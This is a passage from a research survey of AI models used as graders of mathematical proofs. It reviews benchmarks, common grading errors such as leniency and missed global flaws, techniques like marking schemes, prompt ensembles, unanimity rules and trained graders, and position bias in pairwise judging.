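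QEDBench also tests whether graders follow the standard they are given, using two rubrics for each problem. The expert rubric allows a proof to skip steps that are trivial to a specialist. The course-specific rubric requires a derivation from the definitions taught in the course and deducts points for advanced theorems used without proof. Switching from the expert rubric to the course-specific one barely changed GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts, from 0.69 to 0.67.

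Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model's own standard of rigour affects its marks more than its instructions do. The correlations alone can't establish this, because the experts used only the expert rubric, and a judge that followed the stricter course rubric should have given marks further from theirs. The small drop in the judges' marks is better evidence. Their average for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, for example, fell from 0.957 to 0.926. But there are no human marks under the course rubric, so nobody knows how far the average should have fallen.

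### Finding the step that fails

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether graders can find the error itself. People with advanced mathematical training labelled each step of 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent competition problems. The labelling took more than 500 hours and produced 1,860 labels, 42% of them "incorrect". Any step that relied on an earlier mistake also counted as incorrect, so a grader that looked at each step in isolation would do badly.

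Pandit and colleagues tested 29 graders. GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on single steps. Weaker graders marked almost every step as correct. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each accepted about 98% of the correct steps, but GPT-4.1 rejected only 14% of the flawed ones and Claude Sonnet 4 only 44%.

Models found it harder to locate the first mistake than to notice that something was wrong. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 89.7% when judging whether a whole solution was correct, but 70.6% when naming the first flawed step. This rose to 76.7% when it labelled every step and the researchers took the first step it rejected as its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved even more with this method, but some weaker models became worse at finding errors.

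GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all best at catching mistakes in solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. A grader's record on an older model's proofs may therefore overstate how well it will grade a newer model's.

### Errors in research papers

Research papers are longer than competition solutions, and specialist reviewers can miss errors in them. In one of the 100 papers that Barkallah and colleagues collected for ArxivMathGradingBench, the proof of a lemma overlooks one of the two equations that define a set. In the revision note, the paper's authors say that the mistake affects the main result and that they do not know whether that result is true.

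Graders receive the whole paper and list the locations of suspected errors. Barkallah and colleagues ran each of two methods eight times with GPT-5.4 mini and combined each method's objections. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors and raised several objections per paper that matched none of them, though some of these may be real, unreported errors. The scoring is generous because an objection counts if it points to the right lemma or theorem, whatever reason it gives.

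One of the two methods simply asks the model to check the paper. The other, pseudo-formalization, first has the model rewrite the proof in self-contained pieces. Each piece states its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, still in ordinary language. The model compares the rewritten proof with the original and repairs any differences. It then checks each piece separately, assuming that any earlier results the piece uses are correct. Finally, it reviews all the objections and decides which ones matter.

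The benefit of rewriting a proof is clearest when the proof treats an earlier result as stronger than it is. In a solution to a 2024 IMO problem, one proposition showed that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this proposition as if it showed that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. In a long proof, the proposition and the lemma may be pages apart, but in the rewritten version the proposition is next to the argument that misuses it, and the model caught the mistake.

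Rewriting improved results on all three benchmarks that Barkallah and colleagues used. On the research papers, it found more of the known errors and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. On Hard2Verify, both methods found around 90% of the flawed steps after eight runs, but rewriting produced 28% fewer false alarms. On the 16 research-level proofs with referees' reports, rewriting increased the share of errors that GPT-5.5 found in a single run from 54% to 66%. That is only about three more of the 24 errors, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

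Part of the improvement seems to come from the rewriting itself. On Hard2Verify, a single check of the whole rewritten proof still worked better than a check of the original. However, a model may accidentally correct an error while rewriting a proof, and the later checks would then pass the rewrite even though the original was flawed. The rewrite is compared with the original to prevent this, but the same model makes the comparison.

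### Recurring mistakes in marking

Graders sometimes repeat a flawed step as if they had checked it. In a solution that deserved 1 point out of 7, one inequality lacked a proper derivation. With a key, GPT-5 mini called the argument containing it "clear and valid" and gave the solution 7 in all 16 attempts. Without a key, it criticized the inequality as "asserted without clear derivation". The approving comment included no reasoning to show whether the model had tested the step or only restated it.

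Model graders also **fill in missing steps** without flagging them. In one Hard2Verify solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials were equal at a single point and then treated them as identical. Equality at one point isn't enough, since x and x² are both 1 at x = 1 but are different polynomials. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, grading the solution, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

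Even when a model finds an error in a proof, it may grade the proof as if the error had been corrected. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out a wrong index in a proof by induction, dismissed it as "a transcription slip" and gave the proof full marks 16 times out of 16, while the experts gave it a mark of 5. When Ospanov and colleagues told the same model to argue for a mark of 5, it called the wrong index "a critical algebraic error". So the model could identify why the index mattered, but by default it graded the proof charitably.

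**Missing a global flaw** means judging the parts of a proof correctly, or nearly so, but overlooking that they depend on something false. Gemini 3 Pro makes this mistake in an example from Ospanov and colleagues, even though they suggest that larger models avoid it. The model marked a solution to a problem about cupcakes, whose setup relied on faulty links between people and single cupcakes. It took off points for the setup but gave full credit for both later parts, "despite the initial setup error". It most often gave the solution a 6, when the correct mark was 0.

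Graders also sometimes mark too low because they **penalize a valid but unusual method**. On QEDBench's algorithms problems, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 marked slightly below the experts, by at most 0.07 on average. Gonzalez and colleagues think the models were probably penalizing correct pseudo-code that "deviates from training templates". The geometry proof that ProofAutoGrader gave 0 and an expert gave 6 is a clearer case.

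Graders also **misjudge partial credit**, often by giving points for stating a result when the marking scheme requires a proof of it. One USAMO geometry scheme rewards a proof that a point M is the centre of the circle through A, F and P. With that scheme, Kimi-K2.5 gave a flawed solution full credit for this part and 7 points overall. Without the scheme, the model flagged several of the steps leading to the claim and gave an average of 1.94, close to the experts' mark of 2.

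Grading each solution repeatedly removes few of these mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro gave 38 of the solutions the same mark all 16 times, and its most common mark for each solution was about 1.4 points too high on average.

### Do the strongest models still make these mistakes?

Most of the graders above date from 2025 or early 2026, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent evidence comes from a public number theory challenge held in July and August 2026. Entrants, most of whom used AI, submitted proofs of formulas for constants such as π. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compares expert verdicts on 137 of these proofs with those of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which are recent but not the most capable models. The possible verdicts were correct, partial and major issues.

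The models agreed with the experts on 66.2% of verdicts, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched the experts on 39.4%. The models were more lenient than the experts in 20.0% of verdicts and stricter in 13.9%, a far more balanced split than in the 2025 marking.

The models accepted a flawed proof as correct in only 7.1% of all verdicts. QEDBench's 38% is a share of flawed proofs only, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But the experts' most common verdict covered 39.4% of the proofs, so between about 61% and 79% of the proofs must have been flawed, and the models accepted roughly 9–12% of those. In most of their lenient verdicts, the models rated a proof "partial" when the experts had found major issues.

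This looks like real progress, but the proofs and the standards differ too much to say how large it is. The experts read AI-written summaries of the submissions and used OpenAI's Codex in their checks, which may have brought their verdicts closer to the models'.

Sorani and colleagues then gave the graders summaries of each submission's proof and code, with lists of possible problems. Acceptances of flawed proofs fell from 7.1% to 4.9% of verdicts, but the graders were now stricter than the experts in 18.0% of cases, and overall agreement fell to 63.3%. The extra material had mostly made the graders harsher, which is a particular concern here because some correct submissions took a different route from the official solution. One of these, by an entrant with no higher education in mathematics, was simpler.

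The strongest models would probably do better than these three, but newer models don't always mark better. On Trojan-Bench, the preview of Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the experts less than the older and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, mainly because it was more lenient. As solvers improve, they make fewer obvious mistakes, so the flawed proofs that remain are likely to be the most convincing ones. At the 2026 IMO, graders from four companies all gave NVIDIA's system too high a mark on the same two problems.

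The 2025 percentages are a poor guide to what a current grader can do. The recurring mistakes are more useful because a developer can test a new grader for them, for example by giving it a proof whose first step is false and whose later steps all depend on that step.

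## What makes a proof grader more accurate

A developer who wants a more accurate proof grader can choose a stronger model, give it a key, rewrite its prompt, have it mark each proof several times or train it for the job. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* uses one set of proofs, ProofBench, to test all of these methods except training. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each attempted 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, and experts marked the resulting 435 proofs from 0 to 7.

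The experts worked from marking schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted using reference solutions. They judged about 85% of the schemes to be good. They could depart from a scheme when a proof used another valid approach. When more than one expert marked a proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

### The model and the key

The researchers tested six models as graders, each with four amounts of help. The table gives the mean absolute error in points.

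| Grader | Scheme and solution | Scheme only | Solution only | No key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 1.83 | 2.37 | 3.00 |

Among the five models that reason at length before answering, having a key matters more than the choice of model. With a full key, their errors differ by only 0.4 points, while removing the key adds between 0.5 and 1.5 points to each one's error. A developer using any of these five without a key would have gained more by adding a marking scheme than by switching to the best model. The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters much more than the key, but that conclusion depends on including GPT-4o, the only one of the six models tested that does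 not reason at length before answering.

A reference solution helped much less than a marking scheme. Adding the solution to the scheme improved only o3's grading, perhaps because o3 had been marking about 0.4 points too low with the scheme alone. The solution raised every model's average mark by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This removed o3's bias, but most of the other models were already too lenient and became more so.

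A grader without a key has trouble judging how much progress an incomplete proof makes. When o3 had no key, its marks bunched towards the middle of the scale. It marked the weakest proofs (those worth 0 to 2) about 1.7 points too high on average, and it gave the best proofs (those worth 5 to 7) about 0.8 points less than it did with a key.

This bunching may explain why GPT-5, grading without a key, marked about a point too high on ProofBench but more than half a point too low on Trojan-Bench, the set of USAMO solutions with planted errors. Most ProofBench proofs earned low marks, so a grader that avoids the extremes tends to mark them too high. The Trojan-Bench solutions had target marks chosen at random from the whole scale, which leaves more room to mark too low.

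A marking scheme also shows the grader which standard the experts applied. When the researchers replaced the schemes the experts had used with newly drafted ones, o3 graded less accurately, even when the same model had drafted both from the same prompt. So part of the benefit in the table comes from using the same scheme as the experts, and a developer who drafts a scheme for a new problem should expect a smaller gain.

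### Cheap models with a reference solution

The strongest models can cost a hundred times as much to run as small ones. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* compares three cheap open models with two expensive ones on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. Each grader had a reference solution but no marking scheme, and a mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

| Grader | Agreement with experts on pass or fail | Cost of marking 200 proofs |
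|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | – |

The order of the top models means little. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, graded the same proofs four times, scoring 87.5% at best and 85.1% on average. On all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark, it scored 84.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 87.3%. The sample does support the weaker claim that these two cheap models were at most about 5 points worse than the expensive ones at deciding whether a proof passes. The expensive models' rankings of the proofs were slightly closer to the experts' rankings, but this lead might disappear in a larger sample.

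The reference solution probably helped the cheap models keep up, since comparing a proof with a correct one takes less mathematical skill than checking it unaided. Naik and colleagues gave their graders no reference solution and found that small open models were up to about 10 points less accurate than the strongest ones. The two studies used different pass marks and mostly different models, so this comparison is rough.

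Extra reasoning can help some models grade more accurately, but not all. On a separate sample, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the experts rose from 72% at its lowest reasoning setting to 84% at its highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned about four times as much on its high setting as on its default, and cost four times as much, but its agreement stayed at 84.0%.

### Deriving a marking scheme from solutions

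Many problems have published solutions but no marking scheme. *RefGrader* describes a way to produce one in the course of grading. The researchers collected solutions from an online forum for competition mathematics and had Gemini 2.5 Pro carry out five steps:

1. Group the solutions to a problem by similarity.
2. Find the group most like the proof that needs a mark.
3. Break a solution from that group into main steps, each built around one key idea.
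4. Divide 7 points among the main steps, with rules for partial credit.
5. Look for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference solution, and award points under the scheme.

Only steps 2 and 5 depend on the proof being graded. A developer can do the other steps once per problem and reuse the results, which saves work when there are many proofs to grade.

The researchers tried two refinements of the points system. The first gives more points to ideas that are harder to think of. The model rates the difficulty of each main step from 1 to 5 and divides the points in proportion, so steps rated 1, 2 and 4 would earn 1, 2 and 4 points. The second awards points for proving milestones (intermediate results on the way to the full proof) or equivalent results.

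The table shows the mean absolute error on two sets of proofs written by models. One covers the 2025 IMO and USAMO, and the other covers 90 problems from IMO shortlists, the lists of candidate problems for each year's IMO.

| Grader | 2025 IMO and USAMO | IMO shortlists |
|---|---|---|
| One call, no key | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Reference solution only | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Derived scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Derived scheme, weighted by difficulty | 1.33 | 1.19 |
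| Derived scheme, with milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Derived scheme, with both | 1.50 | 1.36 |

Giving every proof the average mark would have produced an error of 1.87 on the first set and 1.68 on the shortlist problems. The grader without a key had a larger error than this baseline. It could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it almost never gave less than 3, even to proofs that deserved 0.

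The derived schemes largely corrected this. Gemini wrote them, so the improvement cannot come only from copying the experts' scheme, though copying may explain some of the improvement on ProofBench. Extra computation does not explain the improvement from the derived schemes either, since averaging the simple grader's marks over repeated runs brought no consistent gain.

Using both refinements together worked less well than using either alone. The researchers think the refinements conflict because a step's difficulty is specific to one way of solving the problem, while contestants can reach a milestone in several ways.

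### Strict and lenient prompts

On ProofBench, the wording of the prompt affected grading accuracy less than the model or the key did. The researchers compared a flexible prompt, which lets the grader give equal credit for valid alternatives to the marking scheme, with a strict one that penalizes any departure from it. Switching to the strict prompt increased o3's error from 0.96 to 1.10 points but reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.34 to 1.23 and o4-mini's from 1.37 to 1.27. The researchers suggest that weaker models need firmer guidance.

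A simpler explanation is that the strict prompt lowered the average mark by about the same amount for all three models, between 0.30 and 0.37 points. With the flexible prompt, Gemini and o4-mini had been marking more than half a point too high, so lower marks were more accurate. With that prompt, o3 had almost no bias, so a similar reduction made it too harsh. A developer could therefore choose between the two prompts by checking a grader's bias on a few proofs with known marks.

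Prompts can matter much more when there is no key. Naik and colleagues had six models judge proofs from IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and a third set, ProofArena, as correct or incorrect. On the two sets with marks from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct. They tried three prompts:

- **IMOBench** asks for an analysis and a verdict, with few instructions.
- **ProofBench7pt** sets out a marking scale.
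- **GIMO** asks for a strict check of each step.

Balanced accuracy, averaged over the prompts and datasets, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model from Alibaba, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low reasoning setting. The GIMO prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because it led the model to reject many correct proofs. A grader that checks one step at a time may miss how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent gap.

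The small models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which the paper calls a "false negative". They did so 13.3 percentage points more often than the strongest models, while the two groups' average false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. The small models were also less consistent between runs.

Naik and colleagues searched for better prompts to find out whether a small model could detect the errors at all. GPT-5 Mini described the error in each of 140 flawed proofs, using the reference solutions and marking schemes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, then repeatedly rewrote a set of prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, trying to ensure that for each proof at least one prompt led the model to the right error.

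The search produced 12 prompts that together let the model find the error in 137 of the 140 proofs. With the strictest prompt alone, which tells it to assume that a proof is wrong until convinced otherwise, the model found 108. Another prompt makes use of the model's habit of filling gaps without mentioning them, by telling it to repair the proof and to reject any proof that needs specific changes.

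So the small model could recognize nearly all of these errors when a suitable prompt directed its attention to them. However, the researchers used GPT-5 Mini's descriptions to define the right error, and they inspected only 15 of them. Whoever runs the grader also doesn't know in advance which prompt will suit a proof. They could run all 12 prompts and reject every proof the model objects to under any of them, but some of these prompts on their own led the model to reject more than a third of correct proofs.

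### Twelve calls and eight votes

A second search by Claude Code looked for prompts and a voting rule that would recognize both correct and flawed proofs. The resulting grader calls the model 12 times per proof. Five calls use the same general prompt, and the other seven each use a different specialized prompt, such as one that checks whether the conditions of every theorem hold or one that compares what the proof shows with what the problem asks. The grader accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it, so at least three of the specialized calls must accept it.

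On ProofBench, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved without it. Qwen's self-consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. Naik and colleagues report maximum gains across models of 9.1 points in balanced accuracy and 15.9 in self-consistency, although their figures for Qwen imply a 9.7-point gain in balanced accuracy. They tuned the prompts on GPT-OSS-120B with proofs from IMO-GradingBench, so the gains for other models and on other datasets are good evidence that the method generalizes.

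Varying the prompts seems to matter more than making more calls. One long prompt combining all the instructions did about as well as an ordinary prompt. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times was also less accurate than the ensemble of varied prompts, even with a voting threshold chosen after seeing the results. When a model is unsure about a proof, the vote count from repeating one prompt can fall on either side of the threshold, so the verdict can change from run to run.

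Naik and colleagues conclude that frontier models are not essential for checking proofs, but this is less clear when accepting a flawed proof would be especially harmful. With the ensemble, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of the flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 rejected more of the correct proofs, but in a search for proofs, rejecting a correct one usually does less harm than accepting a flawed one.

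### Averaging repeated marks

Repeating the same prompt and combining the marks can reduce random variation. On ProofBench, o3 marked every proof five times with the full key. The average error of a single run was 0.98 points, and taking the median of the five marks reduced it to 0.926.

ProofGrader combines o3, a marking scheme, a reference solution, the flexible prompt and five marking runs per proof. It came within one mark of the experts on 77.7% of proofs, 10 percentage points below the experts' agreement with one another. It was also good at picking the best of 16 proofs. The repeated runs contributed only about 0.06 points of its accuracy, compared with about 0.7 from the key.

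More elaborate procedures did not reliably help. In one, the grader gave a verdict and listed the proof's errors, then used the list to choose a mark. This reduced o4-mini's grading error from 1.37 to 1.25 points but increased o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. Asking a grader to criticize its own assessment and then give a final verdict made little difference.

In the 50 serious disagreements with the experts that the researchers examined, ProofGrader marked too high about as often as too low. It sometimes gave a proof credit for following the structure of the marking scheme even when the central claim was false. In other cases it deducted points twice for one flaw or required justification for very small steps.

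### Rejecting a proof after a single objection

Majority voting is a poor way to catch a subtle error. Suppose a grader has a 30% chance of noticing the error in each independent reading. The chance that it notices the error in at least three of five readings is only about 16%, so a majority vote catches the error less often than a single reading does. The chance that it notices the error in at least one of the five is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

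In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested rejecting a proof if any of several readings finds a flaw. On IMO-GradingBench, majority voting barely changed the results, while the stricter rule kept improving them as the number of readings increased.

Another version of the grader uses fewer checks on proofs with obvious errors. It reads the whole proof once, then examines each half closely, then each quarter, and stops as soon as a round finds an error, so a proof gets at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. With this method, GPT-5 mini rejected 82% of the flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench, compared with about 66% (calculated from the other published figures) for a single reading. Its acceptance rate for correct proofs fell from 92% to 85%.

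Some of that fall may be due to mistakes in the labels. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that the experts had marked correct and GPT-5 mini had rejected. They decided that the model had found a critical error in ten, a minor one in six and no real error in four. Gemini 3 Pro had found a critical error in eight of the ten proofs it seemed to have wrongly rejected. By contrast, 18 of the 20 objections from a much smaller Qwen model were nonsense. One objection from a strong grader may be enough to reject a proof, but a weak grader given enough chances will object to many sound proofs.

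### Why eight passes are not eight independent checks

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a grader for university-level proofs and had it judge each proof eight times. Their system accepts a proof only if the grader accepts it all eight times. On 94 test proofs, this raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% but lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%.

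If the passes had made independent errors, the rule would have been disastrous for valid proofs. Each pass accepted 81.4% of them, so all eight would have accepted only

0.814⁸ ≈ 19%.

If the eight gradings had been independent, a flawed proof with a 23% chance of passing each one would have had less than a one in 100,000 chance of passing them all (0.23⁸). In fact, 15% of the flawed proofs passed all eight, because the gradings mostly repeated one another and a flawed proof that passed once usually passed every time.

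The rule also made the grader about a tenth more likely to reject both kinds of proof. Rejections rose from 77.0% to 85.0% for flawed proofs and from 18.6% to 20.6% for valid ones. The change was worthwhile because a single pass already rejected flawed proofs far more often than valid ones. But with only 94 proofs, the 2-point rise for valid proofs amounts to fewer than two proofs, so the true increase could easily be larger.

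Requiring unanimity can make graders reject many more correct proofs when the proofs are difficult. Moshkov and colleagues tested NVIDIA's graders on 300 proofs, many of them hard to judge. When all eight judgments from the Nemotron model trained on worked examples had to agree, it accepted 4.5% of the flawed proofs and rejected 69% of the correct ones. NVIDIA's 16-out-of-16 rule adds eight judgments from the model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). As noted earlier, this rule accepted 1% of the flawed proofs and rejected 81% of the correct ones.

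Those extra judgments helped because the second grader had different weaknesses. The model trained on worked examples accepted eight flawed proofs, and the other trained model rejected six of them. Eight judgments from the original Nemotron model, which was more lenient, would have removed only two.

The benefit of unanimity also depends on whether the grader is too lenient. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging*, requiring three runs of the same model to agree on a pass raised GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the experts from an average of 85.1% to 88.8%, and the lenient Gemma-4-31B's from 81.0% to 84.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which tends to mark too low, did slightly better with a majority vote.

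With one run of each of the three models, requiring all three to pass a proof gave nearly the same overall agreement with the experts as a majority vote. The two rules differed mainly in the kinds of error they made. The experts had passed 85.5% of the proofs accepted under the unanimous rule, compared with 74.4% under a majority vote. But the unanimous rule accepted only 77.7% of the proofs that the experts had passed, while a majority vote accepted 91.2%.

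A grader that rejects a proof after any objection also needs a way to ignore trivial ones, such as typos. In pseudo-formalization, the model filters these out in a final review of the objections, and Barkallah and colleagues let the user set how strict that review is.

### Searching for the fairest mark

Requiring unanimity suits pass-or-fail decisions, but it does not determine which mark an incomplete proof deserves. Ospanov and colleagues developed MABGrader, which has a model write an argument for each possible mark and then judge the arguments.

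The model first writes a case for each mark from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as a judge and rates how fair one of these cases is, from 1 to 5. The system rescales the rating to a number between 0 and 1, so a 1 becomes 0, a 3 becomes 0.5 and a 5 becomes 1. After rating every case once, it chooses which one to rate again with a formula that statisticians developed for gamblers facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. In round t, it picks the mark g with the highest value of

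average rating of g + c√(2 ln t / N),

where N is the number of times the judge has already rated the case for g. The average favours marks that have done well so far, and the square root favours those the judge has rated only a few times. The constant c sets the balance between the two, and Ospanov and colleagues used c = 0.25 and 16 rounds.

Suppose that after eight rounds the case for a mark of 1 is rated 1, the case for a 6 is rated 0.75, and the rest are rated lower. In round 9 the system returns to the case for a 1, and the judge gives it 0.5. Its average falls to 0.75, equal to the average for a 6. In round 10, the formula gives 0.75 + 0.38 = 1.13 for a 1 and 0.75 + 0.54 = 1.29 for a 6, so the system tests the case for a 6. The system spends few rounds on marks that look implausible.

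The table compares MABGrader with a majority vote over 16 ordinary marks made with ProofGrader's prompt. Both used a key to mark the 48 USAMO solutions in Trojan-Bench.

| Model | Kappa, majority vote | Kappa, MABGrader | Bias, majority vote | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |
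| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |

Ospanov and colleagues report an average improvement of 26.4% in kappa, but the best grader did not improve at all. The three that improved had all been giving marks more than a point too high. Having to consider the case for a low mark seems to have lowered their marks, and a stricter prompt might have done the same. Removing the bias was not enough to make a grader reliable. Kimi-K2.5's average mark was nearly right, but it still agreed poorly with the experts on individual solutions.

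MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, because the model writes and judges each case by comparing it with them. It therefore cannot be used for new research, where neither exists.

### Training a model to grade

A developer can also train a grader on marked proofs. Kong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model, on about 2,000 proofs. Experts had analysed the proofs, separating fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. The table shows how the grader changed as the researchers added each part of their method. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the other two columns.

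| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.1% | 51.6% | 63.9% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward for the right verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| More expert analyses | 56.8% | 79.8% | 68.3% |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% |
| Eight passes that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.2% |
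| *GPT-5.5, for comparison* | 63.2% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared the grader's analysis with the expert's so that the grader could be rewarded for good reasons. It checked whether the grader had reached the right verdict, found the right errors and explained them properly. This is a form of meta-verification, and GPT-OSS-120B's assessments matched those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

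Rewarding a grader for its reasons as well as its verdicts raised the share of flawed proofs it rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%, without reducing the share of valid proofs it accepted. In DeepSeekMath-V2, a similar reward had improved the grader's explanations but not the accuracy of its scores. Here the verdicts seem to have improved too, although on 94 proofs the gain is only a few extra rejections.

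The largest improvement came from changing the mix of training proofs. The researchers had chosen difficult proofs for the experts to analyse, and most were flawed. As more of these were added, the grader's acceptance of valid proofs fell to 56.8%. The researchers then had models repair about 1,200 flawed proofs, following the experts' suggestions, and added the results as valid examples. Acceptance of valid proofs rose to 81.4%, while rejection of flawed proofs fell by less than 3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 checked the repairs, so any errors they both missed would have entered the training data as valid mathematics.

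The finished grader was about 10 points more accurate than GPT-5.5, a much more capable general model. However, GPT-5.5 had no special training and judged each proof in a single pass. The test proofs were new to the trained grader, but its training probably included other attempts at some of the same problems.

Formal proofs can supply training labels without a human marker. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses proofs in ordinary language paired with versions in Lean. The grader labels every step correct or incorrect. For a proof that contains an error, its reward for these labels is

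share of correct steps labelled correct × share of incorrect steps labelled incorrect.

In a proof with errors, a grader gets zero reward if it labels every step as correct, because the second factor is zero, or every step as incorrect, because the first factor is zero. If a proof has eight correct steps and two incorrect ones, a grader that properly labels six of the correct steps and one of the incorrect steps gets 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. For a proof with no errors, the grader gets the reward only if it labels every step as correct.

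Planted errors are another source of labels that take little effort to produce. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 add errors to correct solutions from four competitions and trained two Qwen models on the results. With a key, the smaller model's kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35 and the larger one's from 0.36 to 0.47. Both also became much less lenient. Without a key, their kappas after training were only 0.07 and 0.06, hardly better than chance.

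## Biases that change a verdict when quality has not changed

A grader may prefer a response because it came first, because it is longer or because its style is familiar. To measure such a bias, researchers keep the quality of the responses fixed, change one feature and count how many verdicts change. Order is the easiest feature to test, since swapping two responses leaves their text unchanged.

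### One hundred pairs in both orders

Suppose a grader compares 100 pairs of responses, then compares them again with each pair in the opposite order.

| What the grader chose | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same response both times | 70 |
| Whichever response came first | 22 |
| Whichever response came second | 8 |

The verdict changed on 30 of the 100 pairs when the order of the responses was swapped. Counting only how often the first response won would hide most of this, because each of the 70 stable pairs gives one win to each position. The first position won both comparisons in 22 of the other pairs, so it won 70 + 2 × 22 = 114 of the 200 comparisons, or 57%.

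Some of the 30 changes may be unrelated to order. A grader that guesses on hard pairs will often contradict itself, but about equally in both directions. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 22 to 8 less than 2% of the time, so this grader probably favours the first position.

Repeating comparisons in the same order gives a better control for testing whether response order affects verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two graders changed some of their verdicts on identical reruns, even at the setting meant to make their output least random. Swapping the responses did not significantly change how often verdicts changed, and the same model won all ten reruns in either order. But one of the two competing models was clearly stronger, which could have hidden an order effect that would appear in more closely matched pairs.

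A small addition to the Bradley–Terry formula shows why close pairs matter. *DIAL* (2026) notes that the formula can include a term for order. If the first response has quality a, the second has quality b, and the grader's lean towards the first position is d, the first response wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + d))).

If a grader's bias toward the first response is d = 0.5 in log-odds, the first of two equally good responses wins 62% of the time instead of 50%. If the first response is better by 3 on the same scale, the bias only raises its chance of winning from 95% to 97%.

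A changed verdict is therefore a useful sign that the grader is uncertain. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four graders on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions. Verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped matched the benchmark's label 60–69% of the time, so they were still wrong about a third of the time. When the verdict changed, the one given in the original order matched the label only 47–51% of the time. (Over both orders the figure must be exactly 50%, because one of the two opposite verdicts matches the label.)

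*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) combines the two verdicts into one. A response wins if the grader picks it both times, or picks it once and calls a tie once. If the grader picks a different response each time, the result is a tie. In the example above, 30 pairs would become ties.

The rule doubles the number of comparisons. *Will the Judge Flip?* reports that a simple classifier could predict many flips from the grader's internal activations during the first comparison, so a developer might run the second only when a flip seems likely.

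### The favoured position varies

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described graders' biases towards answers in a particular position, longer answers and their own answers. Order still affects many newer graders, some much more than others. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three small or inexpensive models judge 1,120 pairs in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25% of them, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%. A grader that chose at random, without favouring either position, would be inconsistent on at most two-thirds of pairs, even if it could declare ties, so Llama's result suggests that it strongly favours one position.

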